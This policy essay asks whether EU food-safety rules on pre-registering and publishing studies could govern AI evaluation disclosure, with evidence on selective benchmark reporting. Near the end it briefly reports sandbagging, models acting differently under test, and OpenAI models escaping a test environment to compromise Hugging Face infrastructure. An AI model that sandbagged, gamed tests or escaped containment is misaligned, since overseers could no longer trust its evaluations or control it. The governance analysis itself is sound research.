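# The EU food-chain Transparency Regulation (2019/1381) as a model for disclosing AI evaluations

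## What the regulation requires and why it was adopted

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide, food additive or novel food (roughly, one that Europeans did not eat in any quantity before 1997) in the European Union must first show that the product is safe. The company pays for the safety studies, chooses the laboratory and sees the results before any authority does. It therefore has a motive and an opportunity for selective reporting, publishing the favourable results and leaving out the others. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are in a similar position, because they test the models they hope to sell and largely decide which results outsiders can read. An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For example, an evaluation might measure whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether users can talk it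 into giving help that its developer wants it to refuse.

EU lawmakers responded to this problem in the food chain with *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Transparency Regulation. It amended the General Food Law, the EU's basic food safety statute of 2002, along with eight laws on particular sectors. According to *The European Transparency Regulation*, an overview by the French food safety agency ANSES, those sectors include pesticides, novel foods, food and feed additives, flavourings, materials that touch food, and genetically modified organisms. Since 27 March 2021, companies have had to register their safety studies with the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) before the studies begin, and EFSA publishes the studies once it has an admissible application. EFSA assesses the risks, but the European Commission and the member states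 decide whether to approve the product.

### The glyphosate dispute

EU food law puts the burden of proof on the applicant, which must prove its product safe before selling it. According to the preamble to the Transparency Regulation, this protects people, animals and the environment better than requiring public authorities to prove a product unsafe before banning it. This has the drawback that applicants also generate and submit the vast majority of the studies on which EU risk agencies rely (de Boer, Morvillo and Röttger-Wirtz, 2023, *Fragmented Transparency*).

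Glyphosate, a weedkiller that Monsanto brought to market, made this arrangement publicly controversial. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, concluded that glyphosate probably causes cancer (Environmental Law Reporter, *EU Court Rules Food Agency Must Release Glyphosate Studies*, 2019). That November, EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to be a cancer hazard for humans. IARC had used publicly available research, while EFSA had also considered unpublished company studies that independent scientists could not check. In 2017, a lawsuit by cancer victims in the United States revealed the "Monsanto papers", internal documents about industry's influence over scientific studies. The papers drew further attention to the relationship between companies and agencies like EFSA (Vos, Volpato and Bellenghi, *Independence and transparency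 policies of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)*, 2023).

The same year, more than a million people signed "Ban glyphosate and protect people and the environment from toxic pesticides", a European citizens' initiative. This is a formal petition that the Commission must answer once it passes a million signatures. Besides a ban, the organisers demanded that EU pesticide approvals rest only on published studies, and that public authorities, instead of the industry, commission those studies. The EU did not ban glyphosate, and renewed its licence for five years at the end of 2017. However, the European Parliament's *Transparency and sustainability of the EU risk assessment in the food chain* (2019), a summary of the final act, traces the regulation's origin to the initiative.

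Lawmakers accepted the demand that studies be published, but refused to change who pays for them. The company still designs the study, hires the laboratory and carries the burden of proof, and the new rules are meant to stop it from hiding the results. Much of the argument over whether the regulation is a good model is about whether publication alone is enough.

The Commission presented its proposal in April 2018. Shortly before Parliament and the Council held their final votes on it in spring 2019, the EU's General Court ruled on two attempts to obtain glyphosate studies under the older laws on access to documents. In one case, Anthony Tweedale had asked EFSA in 2014 for two toxicity studies behind glyphosate's acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day over a lifetime without appreciable risk. In the other, four Green members of the European Parliament, including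 Heidi Hautala, sought parts of the cancer studies, as reported in Agence Europe's *EFSA should have published toxicity and carcinogenicity studies of glyphosate*. They wanted the methods and results of 12 unpublished cancer studies, according to Burchi (2019) in *European Court Annuls Prior Judgments to Protect Testing Information*.

On 7 March 2019 the court annulled EFSA's refusals in both cases. De Bandt's *EFSA's decisions refusing access to the toxicity and carcinogenicity studies*, a law firm's note, explains that EU law presumes an overriding public interest in information that relates to emissions into the environment, so a company cannot invoke its commercial interests to keep such information secret. The parties disputed how broad this category is, and the court interpreted it broadly. According to its press release, reproduced in the European Ombudsman's *Judgments of the General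 Court* (2019), the public has an interest in knowing what enters the environment and also in understanding how it could affect the environment. Toxicity studies help the public understand those effects.

These rulings helped people who knew what to ask for and could wait, as Tweedale did for almost five years. Their reasoning suited a chemical that farmers spray on fields, and would presumably have been harder to apply to a sweetener or a protein powder. The Transparency Regulation, which Parliament and the Council adopted on 20 June 2019, covers all of these products and requires disclosure even if no one requests it. It entered into force that September, but companies and EFSA had until 27 March 2021 to prepare.

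### Advice and notification

A company can consult EFSA before any study exists. Article 32a, which the Transparency Regulation inserted into the General Food Law along with the other articles below, lets a potential applicant ask EFSA's staff what rules apply and what an application must contain. The advice does not bind the scientific panels that later assess the product, and the staff who give it may not do preparatory work on that application or help design the studies. EFSA can explain study design only where its published guidance already covers the point, according to its slides for applicants, *The Novel Food Application Process* (2025). The European Commission's proposed *European Biotech Act* (December 2025) would extend the advice to study design, according to Green Queen's *‘Missed Opportunity’: EU Biotech Act Excludes Novel Foods from Regulatory Sandboxes*.

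Article 32b requires a company to notify EFSA "without delay" of any study that it commissions or carries out to support an application. The company must give the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the starting and planned completion dates. It does not have to state a hypothesis or say how it will analyse the data. EFSA can therefore notice if the company later leaves the study out, but not if it changed its analysis halfway through.

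A laboratory in the EU must separately notify EFSA of the same study and name the company that commissioned it. EFSA can then compare the company's notifications with the laboratory's, so a company can hide a study only if the laboratory also breaks the law. Laboratories outside the EU have this duty only if an agreement with their country provides for it. Otherwise, EFSA has only the company's notification.

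Article 32b requires companies to register studies "without delay". EFSA tells applicants that this means "before the starting date", though the article itself does not specify that. EFSA's interpretation matters because a company that could wait for the first data could avoid registering studies that began badly.

It also makes the exact starting date important. EFSA's implementing rules define it as the day the laboratory expects to collect the first data specific to the study. If that day is hard to estimate, the starting date is the day someone signs the protocol or, for a study without an established protocol, the day the company defines the study plan. German officials told EFSA in June 2024 that this was still unclear to them and to many applicants. Their slides, in EFSA's *Feedback from Member States* (2024), describe three real studies whose reports contain several candidate dates.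 One dossier gave a starting date of 21 March 2021, which did not appear in the study report. That was six days before the notification duty took effect, so the choice of date may determine whether a company had to notify such a study.

EFSA has also had to settle what counts as one study. A company testing how a novel food keeps over its shelf life may take samples at many points, but if all the measurements follow one plan, it files a single notification before the first. Analyses of a product's composition, including its impurities, need no notification, and neither do whole genome sequencing or measurements of physical and chemical properties. A company may withdraw a study from the database but must justify the withdrawal.

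### What happens when a study is missing

A company that breaks these rules faces a delay. Every application must pass an admissibility check (called validity in some food laws) before its assessment begins. Two of the three penalties in Article 32b temporarily block the application at this check, and the third applies when EFSA finds the breach only later.

| Problem | Consequence | The six-month wait |
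|---|---|---|
| The application relies on a study that nobody notified beforehand (Article 32b(4)) | The application is inadmissible. The company may resubmit it after notifying the study. | Runs from the notification. Only then does the admissibility check of the new application begin. |
| The application leaves out a study that the company or the laboratory notified (Article 32b(5)) | The application is inadmissible. The company may resubmit it with all the notified studies. | Runs from the day the company submits the missing studies. Only then does the new check begin. |
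| EFSA discovers during the risk assessment that the application does not include the notified studies in full (Article 32b(6)) | The deadline for EFSA's opinion stops running. | Runs from the day the company has submitted all the data. Only then does the deadline run again. |

A valid justification avoids the penalty in all three situations. For novel foods, the applicant submits the justification with the application, and EFSA evaluates it during the admissibility check. Article 32b provides for no fines, but the wait costs a company money because it cannot sell its new product until the authorisation arrives.

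Suppose a company supports a novel food with six studies but notifies EFSA of only five. The sixth, a feeding study in rats, starts on 5 May 2025 at a laboratory outside the EU that has no duty to notify, and the company forgets to do so itself. The company applies on 2 February 2026 with all six studies. Within the 30 working days allowed for its check, EFSA notices that the rat study is not in its database and finds the company's explanation inadequate. In mid-March the Commission declares the application invalid. The company notifies EFSA of the rat study on 1 April and resubmits the same dossier a few days later.

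The check of the new application does not begin until 1 October 2026, six months after the notification. If this second check also takes 30 working days, it ends in mid-November, and EFSA then has nine months to assess the novel food. Its opinion is due in August 2027, eight months later than if the company had submitted the notification on time, assuming in both cases that EFSA does not pause the assessment to request more information. The delay results from one missing form, which requires little more than a title, a laboratory and two dates.

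If the rat study showed liver damage and the company left it out of the application as well as the database, EFSA would see five notified studies and five submitted ones. The two lists would match, so no penalty would apply. If the laboratory were in the EU and had filed its own notification, the comparison would reveal the missing study and the second penalty in the table would follow. The penalties are strict for a company that submits a study it forgot to register, but whether they reach a company that conceals one depends almost entirely on the laboratory's notification.

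The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, received one about how the Commission and EFSA apply these consequences to late notifications for novel foods (*Case 2372/2023/KW*, 2024). The Ombudsman closed the case in December 2024 without finding maladministration.

Under Article 32b(7), EFSA may publish the notified information only if it receives a corresponding application, and only after it has decided which parts of the accompanying studies to disclose. Until then, as de Boer and colleagues note, only applicants and laboratories have access to the register. If the company in the example had seen the liver damage and dropped the product, nobody outside EFSA would learn from the register that the study had taken place, and EFSA would hold a title and some dates but no results. This may not matter much for a food that is never sold, but it does matter to a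 competitor about to test a similar substance on more rats.

### Consultation and verification

Article 32c provides for public consultation at two points. The first is when a company wants to renew an existing authorisation. The company must tell EFSA which studies it intends to perform and how. EFSA then consults the public on those plans, including the design of the studies, and advises the company in light of the comments. EFSA's user guide (2021) allows three weeks for comments and a further 30 working days for the advice. Renewals are treated this way because the product has been on the market for years and other people know something about it. The law does not provide for consultation on study design for first applications.

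The other consultation applies to both new products and renewals. As soon as EFSA publishes an application, it must ask the public whether other relevant data or studies exist. A university group with an unfavourable result can send it in before EFSA has formed its opinion. If the deadline leaves too little time to consider the responses properly, EFSA may get up to seven extra weeks. EFSA does not have to consult the public on information that the company supplies later, during the assessment.

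Article 32d comes closest to meeting the demands of the citizens' initiative. In "exceptional circumstances of serious controversies or conflicting results", the Commission may ask EFSA to commission studies to verify the evidence, paid for from the EU budget. A dispute like the one between IARC and EFSA is the obvious case for using this power. The Commission decides, so neither EFSA nor a member state can order such a study alone. Industry still bears the burden of proof, according to the preamble.

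### Publication and confidentiality

Article 38 requires EFSA to publish the data and studies that support an application, including anything the applicant adds later, without waiting for a request. EFSA publishes them once the application is admissible, at the start of the risk assessment and usually many months before its opinion. Readers can search, download and print the files. EFSA must also publish a summary of any advice it gave the applicant before it applied. Vos and colleagues found in 2023 that EFSA was the only EU agency to publish application studies systematically.

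Copyright and data exclusivity rules still apply after publication, so competitors may not use the studies as they like. The exclusivity rules protect the investment of the company that produced the data. Anyone who opens the files must first acknowledge these restrictions.

An applicant can ask EFSA to keep parts of its application confidential, but Article 39 allows this for only four kinds of information:

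- the manufacturing or production process, including its innovative aspects
- commercial links between a producer or importer and the applicant or authorisation holder
- commercial information about sourcing, market shares or business strategy
- the quantitative composition of the product.

The entries on manufacturing and composition do not cover information relevant to assessing safety. A company can therefore keep its recipe secret, but not the level of a contaminant that affects the product's safety. Laws on particular sectors add further items to the list. Even for a listed item, the applicant must demonstrate that disclosure could significantly harm its interests. Vos and colleagues report that EFSA presumes the harm is not significant if it amounts to less than 5% of annual turnover or if the document is more than five years old. In slides on the draft of these rules, EFSA described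 such presumptions as rebuttable.

EFSA may disclose even information that qualifies for confidential treatment when urgent action is essential to protect health or the environment. It must disclose such information when the information forms part of the conclusions of a scientific opinion and relates to foreseeable effects on health or the environment. Article 39c therefore requires EFSA, before it issues an opinion, to review everything it has agreed to keep confidential.

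Under Articles 39a and 39b, a company that wants parts of its dossier kept confidential submits two versions, one complete and one with those passages blacked out. EFSA publishes the redacted version as soon as the application is admissible, so a dispute over a few passages does not delay the rest. It then examines each request. If it intends to refuse, it tells the company why, and the company has two weeks to reply or withdraw its application. EFSA must decide within 10 weeks of receiving the request. The company then has two weeks to ask for a review, which suspends disclosure, and EFSA has three weeks to decide again. EFSA must wait at least two more weeks before publishing the passages. A company that uses every step can keep a passage out of public view for about 17 weeks even if its request has no merit, and it can then sue before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

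If a company withdraws its application before EFSA's decision on confidentiality is final, the authorities must not publish the information it wanted to protect. Journalists and researchers can still request documents under the older laws, which the Transparency Regulation expressly leaves intact. The Tweedale and Hautala rulings should still help them when they request documents about pesticides.

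Article 39e covers personal data separately. EFSA always publishes the applicant's name and the author names on published studies, but it generally withholds the names and addresses of people who took part in tests on vertebrate animals or in obtaining toxicological information. Apart from this protection for individuals, the general grounds for secrecy are all commercial. Article 39 does not list the danger that readers could misuse a study as a ground for withholding it.

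## The case for applying these rules to AI evaluations

Nobody appears to have proposed the Transparency Regulation by name as a model for AI, though some papers on AI governance discuss related regulation. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) cites the General Food Law as an example of risk-based regulation. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the permits that American manufacturers need before they can test a new pesticide. The case for the EU rules therefore has to come from people who support their individual requirements: registration of evaluations before they start, full reporting of the results, and publication.

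An AI developer has an incentive to make its model look good, and can do so by reporting only the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) on which it does well, or by choosing the most favourable way to score them. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for planning and reporting AI evaluations, compares AI developers with drug companies, which often hid evidence that a drug did not work or had side effects. Most countries now make drug companies register the methods of a clinical trial in advance. Carro and colleagues found that the largest AI developers' recent model reports contain very little about whether the company ran other benchmarks and left them out. Two of the paper's ten authors work at the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces EU rules on general-purpose models.

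### Evidence of selective and thin reporting

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. A provider could test several unreleased variants there, release the one that did best and never publish the other scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also sampled contests from January to March 2025 to look for unreleased models competing under false names, and traced 27 to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

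Picking the highest-scoring variant helps a provider even if all its variants are equally good. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so it is partly luck, and the highest of several estimates is on average higher than a single one. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

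Arena correctly replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. But a provider that picks the best of many scores benefits from that noise. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. More votes shrink the effect, which Arena estimates at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

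Singh and colleagues also simulated larger gains, but these are less convincing. They put the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticised. Arena also denies that it favoured large companies or kept its policy secret.

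Arena has since changed some of its rules. In April 2025 its organisers said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please human voters (quoted in Willison 2025). Arena's policy of April 2026 still lets a provider test several unreleased variants and see the results privately. If the provider then releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The new votes correct for luck, but readers still do not learn how many variants the provider tried. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently. Safety evaluations usually have no equivalent of the new votes, so a lucky result in a model report can remain uncorrected.

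The published evidence about safety evaluations mostly shows sparse reporting, which is less serious than hiding results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist, developed in consultation with 23 experts, for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological risk. It cites the Arena findings as an example of a problem with general capability tests that might later arise in safety testing.

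*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the reports and seven by none. For example, no developer stated concretely what result would have changed its conclusions about what the model could do. Google DeepMind met at most five of the 19 applicable criteria for any one evaluation.

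These reports were among the most detailed of their time, so others were probably worse, though developers may have improved since. But Reed and colleagues examined only the evaluations that the companies chose to present, so their method could not have detected any that were left out.

A virology test of OpenAI's o3 shows how much test design can matter. OpenAI ran the test in a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must find all the correct answers. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement the first format had not shown. OpenAI had disclosed its format before SecureBio published the recommendation, so this is not evidence of cherry-picking. But a developer could run both formats and report only the more reassuring result.

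In *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues examined about 102,000 scores for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the public record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outside party, the outside parties disclosed 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers disclosed none.

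For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers can seldom compare a developer's score with anyone else's. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Different test settings could explain many of these gaps, but that is hard to check when the settings aren't reported.

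Reuel and colleagues' database also has a field for a link to a preregistration, a plan that the evaluator files before seeing any results. The field is empty for all 635 benchmarks. This may partly be because the database draws on sources built to record scores, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect measured safety, also calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". The study found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent safety effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that researchers who measure how much AI helps people with a task often fail to report where they departed from their original plans.

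### What developers must disclose now

According to *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023), the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and disclose a summary of their training content. These duties are in Article 53. The documentation covers testing and evaluation results, but the AI Office receives it only on request. Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them and document attempts to make them misbehave.

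A developer can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice, which is voluntary and which Meta declined to sign. The Open Data Institute (ODI) points out that the documentation under the code's transparency chapter goes to the AI Office and to companies that build on the model. The code only encourages developers to consider publishing it. Under the safety chapter, developers send the AI Office a fuller model report around the time of release, and the public gets at most a summary.

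The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can now demand documentation, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 covers how the Commission gets access to models and conducts proceedings that may end in a fine, according to the institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

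The AI Office could use these powers to uncover an omitted evaluation, but it would first need some reason to suspect that the evaluation existed, much as Tweedale had to know which glyphosate studies to ask for. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers do not have to disclose decisions such as when to stop testing, even though these decisions affect how safe a model appears.

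California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. As adopted, it requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is broadly similar and is due to take effect in January 2027.

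None of these rules appears to require a developer to tell anyone beforehand which evaluations it will run. California's ban on misleading statements might cover a summary that leaves out an alarming result, but the state could act only if it learned of the result some other way, such as from an employee.

### Translating the food rules

**A register of planned evaluations.** An AI developer would notify an authority of each planned evaluation before first scoring a model on it, just as a food company notifies EFSA of a study before starting it. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed a national register in which developers would enter each model before deployment, along with the methods and results of their evaluations. This would give governments more information than they have now, but because developers would enter tests after running them, governments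 could not tell from the register whether any had been left out.

The food register covers studies that a company carries out "to support an application". For AI, it would be safer to define the duty to register evaluations by risk, so that it covers, for example, every evaluation of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Otherwise a developer could run a test, dislike the result and say the test was only exploratory. Developers also repeat automated tests on many versions of a model during training. One entry could cover all runs that follow the same plan, as already happens when a food company samples a product repeatedly over its shelf life.

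An entry as short as a food notification would reveal a missing evaluation, but not a change like the one between the two formats of the virology test. Advocates of preregistration want more detail. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) covers the exact model version, the prompts and any pilot tests. One item on the STREAM checklist is whether the developer stated in advance what would prove its conclusions wrong. Carro and colleagues would let evaluators change their plans if they document and justify the changes.

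*Reproducibility* (2025) argues for making preregistration mandatory in AI research. It acknowledges that preregistration can lengthen projects and cause stress, though researchers who have tried it generally recommend it.

An outside organisation that tests an AI model would file its own entry and name the developer, much as an EU laboratory must file its own entry when it tests a food. This matters more for AI than for food, because a feeding study in rats takes months while a benchmark may take an afternoon. A developer could run the benchmark in secret, look at the score and then decide whether to register the test. With an outside evaluator, it could do this only if the evaluator also broke the rules.

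Many evaluations are internal, however, and involve no second party. The food rules are also hard to apply to laboratories outside the EU, and well-known AI evaluators such as SecureBio and METR are American. The Commission could perhaps make notification a condition for working as a recognised evaluator. Its AI Office has already published a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, on the qualifications and independence such evaluators need.

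**A duty to explain omissions.** A model report would have to account for every registered evaluation, including those that the developer cancelled or abandoned. A developer may have a good reason to abandon a test, such as a software failure or a decision not to release the model. As in the food rules, the developer would avoid a penalty if the authority judged its justification valid.

A developer would publish its evaluations when it releases the model, without waiting for a request, and the authority would make the matching register entries public on the same day. ODI wants future rules to require public documentation. If details could help someone cause harm, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the model report. The food rules have no such arrangement.

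EFSA consults the public on planned studies only for renewals. The closest equivalent in AI is a new model in an existing series, because outsiders already know its predecessor and the developer will probably repeat many of the same tests. A three-week comment period might have given SecureBio enough time to tell OpenAI that the easier format of its virology test could hide further progress. An AI authority could also ask for other relevant data after publication, as EFSA does, which would help with the shortage of second opinions that Reuel and colleagues found.

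### An example with three evaluations

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in June 2027 and registers three evaluations of biological risk in February. In the first, the model has to find mistakes in virology experiments. In the second, experts grade laboratory instructions that the model has written. The developer runs both itself. In the third, an outside evaluator randomly assigns novices to do harmless laboratory tasks with or without the model's help, and files its own notification.

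The model scores below the developer's danger threshold on the first two evaluations. In the trial, novices with the model complete 45% of the steps correctly, compared with 30% for those without it. The developer describes the first two in its model report and concludes that the risk is low.

Under current law, a reader of that report would see two reassuring results and have no reason to suspect a third. With a register, the authority would find three entries from the developer, one from the evaluator and only two results, and would ask the developer to explain the missing one. If half the novices had dropped out and the evaluator had stopped early, the developer could say so and submit the partial data. If the developer replied that the trial had used an earlier version of the model, the authority would ask what had changed since and why the developer had not repeated the trial.

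If the authority rejected the explanation, the report would count as incomplete under the food rules. If the developer then submitted the trial on 1 July 2027, the authority would not start checking the report again until 1 January 2028. A food company would lose half a year of sales, but an AI developer does not need approval to release a model, so lawmakers would have to find another penalty. McKernon and colleagues suggest fining developers a percentage of their turnover if they fail to comply with a model register. Even if the authority did nothing, journalists and researchers would see the third entry when the register opened in June, and could ask the developer about it.

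The register would not help if the developer had run the trial with its own staff and never registered it, because the authority would see two entries and two results. A register of titles and dates also would not help if the developer reported all three evaluations but ran the first with ten different prompts and published only the lowest score. To detect that, the authority would need to know in advance which prompt the developer intended to use.

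## The case against copying them

### No approval to withhold

The main penalty in the food rules is a delay, which would not hurt most AI developers, because their models need no authorisation. A developer could leave an alarming evaluation out of its model report, release the model on schedule and earn money from it while an authority was still asking about the omission. Enforcement is also easier for EFSA, which only has to decline to start work, whereas an AI authority would have to open a case, prove a breach and probably defend its decision in court. A six-month delay would also take up far more of an AI model's commercial life, because developers often replace a model within a year, while a food ingredient may sell for decades.

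EU law now partly answers this. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's draft procedural rules of March 2026 also let it order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Future of Life Institute strongly supports that power in its submission, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). So the Commission can stop a model from being sold even though providers don't need its permission to sell one.

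However, it can punish only breaches of the AI Act, and lawmakers would have to add a duty to register evaluations. Even then, 3% of a year's turnover is about 11 days' revenue, which a developer might be willing to pay to hide a result that would delay its main product by months. Enforcement also takes staff, and the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office did send its first formal requests for information on 24 August, though, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

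The United States acquired something like an approval procedure in 2026 without passing a law. An executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and reportedly got the go-ahead for a broad launch on 8 July.

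The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) tells this story and argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. A later Lawfare article by the same writer makes the same charge in its title (Conner 2026, in *The Many Open Questions*). *What Should Be Done* (2026), from another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, also makes this charge.

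These events show that a government can hold up a release, but not that it would do so over a missing evaluation. Article 32b sets out what a food company must hand over and what happens if it doesn't. The administration finalised the framework in August without publishing it, so outsiders do not know either of these things for AI developers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to put such powers into law. The proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) include mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. The government could block a release, or even a training run, that presented an unacceptable risk, but only through "a well-defined administrative process" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, calls this close to a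 "license to train".

It would still differ from food law, which keeps a food off the market if the authority does nothing, because the AI model would go on sale. The threshold for blocking a model might also be high. A confidential draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A missing test report would not meet that threshold by itself.

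The best reply is that a short waiting period could partly replace an approval procedure. Amodei proposes one before a much more capable model is allowed to help build its successors, and Anthropic already waits 14 days before letting a new model do such research. A law could start the period only once the developer had accounted for every registered evaluation. The developer would then lose time for as long as it withheld a result, as a food company does, and the authority would not have to prove anything first.

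One proposed US framework would require CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release, but CAISI could not block them, and developers could release them anyway if it missed its deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) objects that this requirement binds developers only as far as CAISI can keep up. Food law avoids this problem by making the applicant bear the consequences of an incomplete file.

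### What counts as an evaluation

A laboratory that runs a feeding study gives a known substance to a known number of animals for weeks or months. This takes planning, so registering the study adds little work. AI developers, however, test their models all the time. A developer that ran 40 automated benchmarks on each of 100 versions of a model, using three different prompts, would have 12,000 runs to register. A single entry for all runs under the same plan would make the number manageable, but much testing follows no plan. A researcher chats with the model for an afternoon, notices something odd and makes up a test for it. If the researcher has to file a form first, the test may never happen, and the company's lawyers may prefer it that way.

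It is also harder to define what is being tested. Just Security, comparing AI with medicines, points out that a drug has a known formula, while a model's behaviour depends on fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), on how people use it and on the systems it connects to. Evaluators often test a model before its developer adds safeguards, to see what it can do, and again afterwards, to see what risk remains. Uuk considers both tests necessary. A register entry that named only the benchmark would let the developer choose which of the two results to report.

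Unlike lab rats, models can also behave differently when they detect a test. METR warned that its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that it could not rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed. A developer could publish every result of such a test and still mislead readers.

A narrow duty, by contrast, could let relevant tests go undisclosed. If the law covered only "safety evaluations", a developer could describe an awkward test as debugging, product research or a measurement taken during training. That description might even be accurate, since the same test can serve all of these purposes.

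One solution is to limit the duty to named risk areas and to tests that the developer relies on when deciding to release a model. The list of risks could be short. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 covers four, according to Quartz (2026): biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI development. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. Anthropic (2026) would have these developers test their models for all four risks and publish a summary of the results. A register on this scale would cover few companies, and a small office could probably read all of it.

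The reliance requirement is more useful for limiting which good results a developer can cite than for exposing bad ones, because a developer can always say that it did not rely on a test that went badly. Under the food rules, an application that relies on an unregistered study is inadmissible. An AI developer could likewise explore as much as it wanted, but could not cite a result as evidence of safety unless it had registered the test beforehand. If an exploratory test came out well, the developer would register it and run it again. This is easy for a benchmark that takes an afternoon, so the ease of testing that threatens to flood the register also makes the remedy practical. A trial with human participants would be much more expensive to repeat, so the developer would have to register it from the start.

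The second run would correct for luck, as new votes do on Arena, but not for a test that was too easy.

Developers should have a separate duty to report alarming results from unregistered tests, whatever they call the tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). A register would have shown that OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test, but not that the models escaped, which the test was presumably not designed to measure. Amodei's proposals include mandatory disclosure of serious incidents.

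Developers could still relabel tests that only they know about. Amodei also proposes giving outside evaluators "roughly employee-like access" inside AI companies, mainly to check their safety practices and risk controls. These evaluators could also notice tests missing from the register. They would then serve the same purpose as a food laboratory that files its own notification, a check that internal AI evaluations currently lack.

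### Harm from publication

Publishing an AI benchmark can spoil it for future use, a problem that does not arise with rat studies. Once the questions and answers are online, developers may collect them along with millions of other web pages and train new models on them, perhaps without noticing. The new models can then answer from memory and score higher even if their abilities have not improved. A rule that forced developers to publish complete evaluations would gradually spoil the good tests, and the most carefully written ones would be the most expensive to replace.

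Some evaluations are also dangerous to publish in full. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators may collect the instructions it wrote, the experts' corrections and the prompts that got past its safeguards. A full report would give readers the help that the safeguards were meant to prevent. Article 39 of the food law would do little to stop this, because its general grounds for secrecy are commercial, and a developer would have to present a dangerous laboratory protocol as a trade secret. The US government's June executive order already calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities, with the assessments shared "as appropriate" with developers and researchers.

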